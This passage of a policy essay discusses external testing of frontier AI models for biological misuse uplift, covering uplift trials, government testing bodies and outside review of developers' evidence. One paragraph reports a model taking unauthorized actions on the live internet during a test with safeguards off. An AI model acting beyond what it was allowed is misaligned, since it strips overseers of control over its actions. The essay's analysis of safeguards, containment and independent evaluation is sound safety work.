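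The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so no reviewer saw the dangerous requests at the time. Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to review everything these people had written. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red teaming. Those 62 are very few compared with 133 million exchanges, although this kind of check finds only what the checking model can detect.

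An uplift trial is far smaller, and its organizers can know every participant by name. They can turn off blocking but keep logging. Even the Boston trial would have produced only about 3,000 sessions from its model arm (77 people, 39 sessions each), which a small team could screen with software and read in part. The organizers can also restrict the model to supervised computers at one site and split the dangerous material between tasks as OpenAI did in its GPT-4 study.

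Vetting is slower. In 2024 Anthropic described a plan for partners whose work, such as safety testing, requires weaker safeguards. To compensate for the weaker safeguards, it would assess how trustworthy the partner was and whether the work was beneficial. Automated tests require vetting one organization and a few of its staff, but in a human trial the organization must also vet the participants, and vetting through an intermediary is what failed with the contractors.

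Containment has to cover the model as well as the people. In August 2026 AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The model's cyber safeguards were off, and it had deliberately been given internet access. An outside body that borrows a model without safeguards therefore needs firm limits on what the model can reach, particularly if participants will give it tools and instructions that nobody has checked in advance.

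### What governments get

Two government bodies, AISI in the UK and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US, test models before release. The EU regulates access through its AI Act and a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. In October 2026, the UK announced an AI Biosecurity Lab. Of these arrangements, only the EU code mentions human uplift trials in its terms.

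| Arrangement | Version supplied | Time with it | Safeguards | Human uplift trial on an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Pre-release checkpoints, including two of Mythos Preview | No published period | Off for some tests | None disclosed |
| CAISI | Pre-release models, some of which never reached the public | No published period | Often reduced or removed | None disclosed |
| EU code of practice | Whatever the evaluation requires | 20 working days, as an example of enough time | The version with the fewest, where appropriate | A possible method, with none disclosed |
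| AI Biosecurity Lab | "Trusted" access to leading models | Not stated | Not stated | Not among its first tasks |

AISI comes closest to having everything a trial needs. Developers give it models early, and it runs its own human studies. The terms of access are mostly private. In a press release announcing the UK government's partnership with Anthropic, the technology department, DSIT (2025), said only that the company would keep working closely with AISI to research and evaluate AI capabilities.

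AISI published some results of its human studies in December 2025. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts using models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. AISI checked feasibility in a real laboratory. It also found that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks and that models were more helpful than experts with doctorates in working out why an experiment had failed.

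These findings are compatible with the Boston result, though they look much more alarming. The fivefold figure concerns writing a protocol, whereas people in Boston had to carry out the work. It is also a ratio, and without the two success rates, it could mean a rise from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%. Success by novices with a model is uplift only if novices without one succeed less often. Transformer's account does not tie the results to any unreleased model. If AISI has also run such a trial before a release, it has not shared the result beyond the developer.

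In the US, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It had made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, as MeriTalk reports, and has since renegotiated them. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026) reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and experts from across the government may take part. NIST does not say how long access lasts, and it mentions no human trials.

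The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where researchers could set a realistic task and keep the transcripts secret. But every participant would need clearance, and the public might learn nothing from the result. Recruiting a laboratory's own employees as novices, as the small Los Alamos trial with o1 did, could partly solve the clearance problem, because they would be easier to vet than strangers who answer an advertisement. Government scientists and office staff are not typical novices, though, so such a trial might overstate what an average person could do.

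The EU is the only one of the four to suggest a test period. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it, and it gives developers a recognized way to show compliance with the AI Act. The code lists human uplift studies as one of several acceptable methods but does not require them. Under the code, evaluation teams should get enough time to design, run and analyze their tests, and at least 20 working days is adequate for most risks and methods.

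Twenty working days, or four weeks, covers the two weeks of model access that a planning trial needs, but not the five weeks it takes to get from checkpoint to result. It is less than half the access time that the laboratory trial needs. A developer could use the figure to argue that four weeks is enough for any tester, but a tester could reply that the code ties the time to the method, and that a slow method needs more. The tester's reading seems closer to the purpose of the rule.

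The code also asks developers to bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the developer has searched and found nobody suitable. The first exception could apply to many of the updates that now appear every few weeks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models and demand access to a model to evaluate it. However, the Act does not generally apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, so this power is likely to be more useful for trials after release.

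According to the government's description, which appears in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the AI Biosecurity Lab will be an independent nonprofit that first works on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. It will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's half consists of computing power, credits and trusted access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic offers credits, access and technical support. Nothing in the description concerns unreleased models or measuring misuse.

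It could still produce useful evidence on uplift. The lab will have plenty of beneficial tasks like the one in Frontier Design's crop-protection exercise. If it randomly assigned some scientists to work without the model for a few days, it would have the control arm that Frontier Design's exercise lacked. The scientists would already have permission to use the model, so the trial would not increase the risk of a leak. It would measure uplift for trained scientists, which bears on CB-2 more than on CB-1.

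Money for misuse testing went to AISI instead. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that the government announced an extra £120 million for the institute alongside the lab (the sums are in pounds, despite the headline). That is about $160 million, enough to pay the participants of a Boston-sized trial more than 250 times over, by the rough estimate above. Cost is therefore unlikely to stop AISI from running one on an unreleased model. Limited time with the model and the need for developers' consent are more plausible obstacles.

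### No outside biology test for Mythos 5.1

The outside reviewers who agreed with Anthropic about CB-2, but criticized it for relying on so few experts, also looked at outside testing of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had given outside groups a checkpoint similar to the final model to assess other risks, such as the model acting on its own. For chemical and biological risks, it disclosed no independent assessment of either the model or the unpublished evidence. The reviewers found this highly concerning, especially because Anthropic had become less confident in its conclusion.

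Secrecy about the model cannot explain the difference, since outsiders already had a nearly final version. Anthropic might have had other reasons. A biology test usually needs a version without refusals, and Anthropic suspected that the one it had made from Mythos 5.1 was worse than the real model. Transcripts from a biology test would also be more dangerous if they leaked. Neither is a very strong reason to refuse a small assessment like SecureBio's of GPT-5.5. They are better reasons to refuse a human trial, but the reviewers did not ask for one.

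In the biology testing of Mythos 5.1, Frontier Design took part in the crop-protection exercise and outside experts did some of the red teaming. Anthropic reported the results of both in its own system card. This gives the company outside expertise, but it is not the same as an assessment by outsiders who choose the methods and publish a separate judgment.

The review also gives an example of a question that access would settle quickly. In the RNA design task, Anthropic compares the model with people who had two to three hours. The model got two hours of tool use and a million tokens, which would cost $50 at the price of Fable 5.1. The reviewers put the wage of a suitable scientist at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. If a larger budget would have raised the model's score, the test understated its ability. Outsiders can only suspect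 this from the published card, but a tester with access to the model could check by running the task again with ten million tokens.

### Reviewing the evidence instead of the model

A developer can also show outsiders its evidence without giving them access to the model. The Mythos 5.1 review calls this the minimum that Anthropic should do for a major release. It cites SecureBio, which described the approach in a report on a recent Anthropic Risk Report. The assessor sees all the unpublished data behind the developer's judgment, asks follow-up questions and publishes its own conclusion about the risk.

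For an uplift trial, this would solve several of the problems above. Two or three reviewers would see the hazardous material, instead of dozens of participants. The reviewers wouldn't need accounts or a frozen checkpoint, and they could start after the trial had ended. They could use the participants' scores to redo the statistics and check whether one unusual person had produced the result. They could also use both versions' test scores to check the bridging comparison that Anthropic leaves out of its system cards. For Mythos 5.1, they could have found out which snapshot the red teamers had used by asking the company one question.

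METR (2026) reviewed a different part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, the claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from models automating research. Anthropic gave the reviewers unpublished material for the review, but METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support its claim. METR also published an appendix on how it carried out the review, so readers can judge how far its access went.

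Reviewers cannot change how the developer ran the trial. If the control arm had only three people, a review cannot make up for the small sample. If participants used the model badly, reviewers may see this in the logs, but they cannot tell how much better a skilled attacker would have done. A reviewer can say that the evidence is too thin, as METR did, but someone still has to run a better trial. The approach also works only if the developer hands over inconvenient documents, which reviewers can check by asking questions but cannot guarantee.

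In its June 2026 policy proposals, Anthropic (2026) argues that governments should require the leading developers to engage external evaluators and to disclose results, risks and incidents. Its own Responsible Scaling Policy is more cautious, stating an aim to have credible, independent parties review its Risk Reports. The policy's table of thresholds includes outside review, with at least one "disinterested" reviewer, in the plans for models that automate research. For chemical and biological weapons, the table lists classifiers, red teaming and security measures, but no outside review.

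Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can fill this gap. Since April 2026 it has had the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the Trust did not use this power for the August report, and he urges it to do so for the next one, which is due by about February 2027 under Anthropic's schedule. The August report also disclosed the eleven months without classifiers, which would have given independent reviewers of its biology section a lot to examine.
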